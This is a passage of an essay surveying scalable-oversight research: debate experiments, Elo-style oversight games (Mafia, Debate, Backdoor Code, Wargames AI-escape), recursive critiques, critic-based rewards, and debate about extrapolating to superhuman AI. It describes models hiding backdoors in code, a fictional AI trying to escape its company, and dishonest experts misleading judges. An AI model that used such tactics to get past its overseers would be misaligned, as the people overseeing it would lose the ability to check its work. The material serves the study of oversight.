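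A more capable model also may not be better at defending wrong answers. Developers train models to be honest, and GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran. If the expert gets better only at defending true answers, the curve will overstate how well the benefit lasts.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a much wider range of tasks than the reading questions used in earlier experiments. The models they used are now several generations old, but few later studies cover as many kinds of task.

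| Kind of task | Question sets | What separated judge from expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on short passages), GPQA with a text that explains the answer | The judge couldn't see the text |
| Nothing hidden | MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K (maths), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | The judge was usually a weaker model |
| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | Nothing, since one model filled every role |

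The experiment used 128 questions from each set. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, who had three rounds and submitted the most persuasive of four drafts in each. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro each served as judge.

When the text was hidden from the judges, debate beat answering alone for every judge except Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly, and only narrowly (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro's result could have been chance (p = 0.1), and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better alone. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no less able than the debaters because it was judging itself. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the only informative judges.

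A separate experiment compared five debaters: the same four models, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four drafts. They argued against one another in 512 one-round debates, and each debater's persuasiveness rating was based on win rates. On hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. On the other tasks, neither the ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much.

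All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, an advantage closely related to the agent score difference. This advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, although it did when Khan and colleagues tested persuasive debaters on QuALITY.

These results are easy to over-read because the judge in the main version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater. The experiment therefore mostly covers experts ranging from much weaker than the judge to equally capable. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated it with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge, but only one debater model was clearly more capable than that judge.

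Choosing the best of four drafts raised persuasiveness without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mildly bad sign, because selecting persuasive drafts is an easy way to approximate training a model to win.

### Four games on one scale

Engels and colleagues came closer to drawing the curve. They had many models play oversight games against each other, with each model taking a turn as overseer and as the system trying to get past the overseer. From the win rates they gave every model a separate rating for each role. The ratings predict the overseer's chance of winning:

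chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

Here O is the overseer's rating and S is the system's. The overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when 400 points behind.

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The slope of each line is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. Suppose the slope is 1 for the system and 0.2 for the overseer, and both start with the same rating in the game. If both models gain 400 points of general ability, the system leads by 320 points in the game and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 14%. So a fixed gap in general ability doesn't guarantee a fixed chance of success.

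| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side improved faster | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one hidden killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after three rounds | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden misbehavior in a program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Overseer | 9.4% |

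At this gap, debate is barely better than guessing. Its win rate looks high next to those of the other games because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The slopes are more encouraging. In debates on TruthfulQA, judges improved with general ability and debaters did not, presumably because a more skilful liar also faced a more skilful opponent. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, but on BoolQ neither side improved much.

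Of these games, only debate is related to splitting questions, but the others show how a slope can measure the wrong thing. In Backdoor Code, the system had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong output on one chosen input. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of less capable models, so the steep slope reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding backdoors.

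In Wargames, the AI's general ability made almost no difference to its success. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues limited each side to five actions per turn and told the narrator to be strict, hoping to make skill matter more, but the results hardly changed. Escape could be equally hard for every model, or the narrator might not reward clever plans.

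The percentages in the table also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Take a 400-point gap, slopes of 1 on both sides, and a game in which an overseer has a 300-point advantage over a system of equal general ability:

| Links in the chain | Overseer's lead at each link | Chance per link | Chance that all succeed |
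|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | +100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | +167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |

Two links are best here. Adding more makes each check easier but creates more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues find that a single step seems best if the system has the advantage at equal ability, so a chain can't overcome that advantage. The multiplication also assumes that the links fail independently, although a mistake at one link could make a mistake at the next more likely.

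### Critiques of critiques

A chain strengthens the overseer, whereas Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tried to make the overseer's job easier in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They reasoned that if judging an answer is easier than producing one, judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and likewise for critiques of critiques.

Wen and colleagues' first experiment used only people, 32 graduates who worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Two people answered a question, and two critics each read both answers and gave a verdict. Someone else then read everything and decided. That makes five pieces of work, so they compared the result with majority votes that took about as much effort.

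| Percent correct | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Wen and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, and the last column is never worse than the others. But voting alone also produces most of the gain over one answer. Each test has 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. A critique of critiques beat a vote among critiques by fewer than three questions on every test. A third level of critique, which they tried on two of the tests, beat equal-effort voting by similarly small margins.

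The second experiment is more useful here because the same people judged answers and critiques from a weaker and a stronger expert, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The questions were harder, and most of the judges could not answer them alone.

| Percent correct | Model's answers | People alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
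| Maths, 7B model | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, 72B model | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B model | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

People scored higher with the stronger model, but their lead over the model's own answers was smaller. On maths, people who judged critiques scored 10.2 points above the 7B model's own answers and 7.0 points above the 72B model's. At the highest level, the lead fell from 8.6 points with the 7B model to 2.3 with the 72B model. On English, people who judged the larger model's answers scored 67.2, and the model itself scored 65.6. These differences amount to a few questions, so they could be chance, but they go in the same direction as the invented table above.

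Going one level higher lowered accuracy in all three rows. Wen and colleagues also found that models were notably weak at these higher levels of criticism. Nobody in either experiment was trying to mislead the judge. A dishonest expert who also wrote the critiques could leave the same flaw out of both.

### Verdicts used as training rewards

If developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed work, whereas a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored each verdict as if it were a reward. An expert wrote a solution and argued for it, with or without a critic who could agree or disagree, and the judge said whether the solution was right.

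The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 problems of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but scores only about 41 out of 100.

| Expert → judge | Solved alone (expert, judge) | Points gained from a critic | Judge did its own checking (without critic, with critic) |
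|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B, programs | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B, programs | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash, grids | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5, grids | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

(The last column covers correct verdicts only. With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrinks to 7.3 points.)

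In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. On the programming problems, a second expert arguing for its own solution used about as much computation as a critic but did not close the gap.

The five rows can't be read as a curve because the expert, the judge and sometimes the task change from one row to the next. The size of the gap in solving ability doesn't predict the benefit either. A gap of 8.5 points came with a gain of 14, while a gap of 13.2 came with no gain. A cleaner test would pair the same judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with a series of stronger experts.

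Elasky and colleagues also tested the idea that oversight works because checking a solution is easier than producing one. Every expert they used was better at judging solutions than at producing them, including the two whose criticism didn't help. So for its criticism to help, an expert has to check solutions better than the judge does, not just better than it produces them. The two judges that gained nothing also did less checking of their own after receiving criticism.

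The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Stopping after the opening statements would save computation, but these results provide no evidence that longer debates would let the same judge handle stronger experts. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts, so they leave open whether the later speeches would matter in training.

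### The dispute over extrapolation

None of these experts was far beyond human ability, but the systems people worry about would be. Anyone applying the results to those systems has to judge how far the trends continue.

Engels and colleagues are fairly willing to extend them. They propose measuring the slopes in more realistic settings and using them to estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They call their games a small first step, and their theory includes one reason for caution. They expect performance in any game to be flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise, then level off when it plays perfectly. Models followed this pattern in a simple counting game. For oversight, nobody knows where either side's line levels off. If the judge's line levels off first, a curve that looked safe over the measured range would turn down just beyond it.

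Kenton and colleagues are more cautious and say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow a superhuman AI's arguments at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, had a similar disagreement, about how hard the whole problem is. It opened their 90-minute exchange at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, which gustaf (2026) wrote up for LessWrong in *Transcript*. They took turns stating beliefs, and the listener held his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky expected "superalignment", the alignment of systems much smarter than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

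Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on this problem, is not relying on the curves to continue smoothly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes until models pass human intelligence, after which models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks the AI companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

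If there is such a shift, every experiment in which people have the answer key falls before it. A rising curve would then show that a method has passed a necessary test, but not that it works after the shift. Irving has made a related point about obfuscated arguments, which experiments so far may have been too weak to detect. Yudkowsky's claim is even harder to test this way because it concerns institutions. A laboratory could have a protocol that works and still skip it under commercial pressure, and no measurement of judges would reveal that.

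Negative results extrapolate to stronger experts more reliably than positive results do. If a protocol no longer helps when the expert is slightly stronger than the judge, there is little reason to expect it to help when the expert is much stronger. A protocol that still helps at a small gap may or may not help at a large one.

One way to avoid extrapolating is to use checks whose reliability doesn't depend on the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on such checks. In one of its examples, an expert claims that A times B equals C, where all three are matrices, or large tables of numbers. The judge picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the same list multiplied by C. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If the claim is false, the results differ at least half the time, so it passes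 five such tests at most 1 time in 32. This limit holds however intelligent the expert is, because the expert can't know which lists the judge will pick.

The guarantee depends on knowing how often a check catches a false claim, and on the judge carrying out the check correctly. Both are plausible for arithmetic, or for a schedule that the judge can compare with fixed records. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an experiment gives good evidence that a model is scheming. In the same paper's experiments, models questioned each other on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, without known error rates. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.
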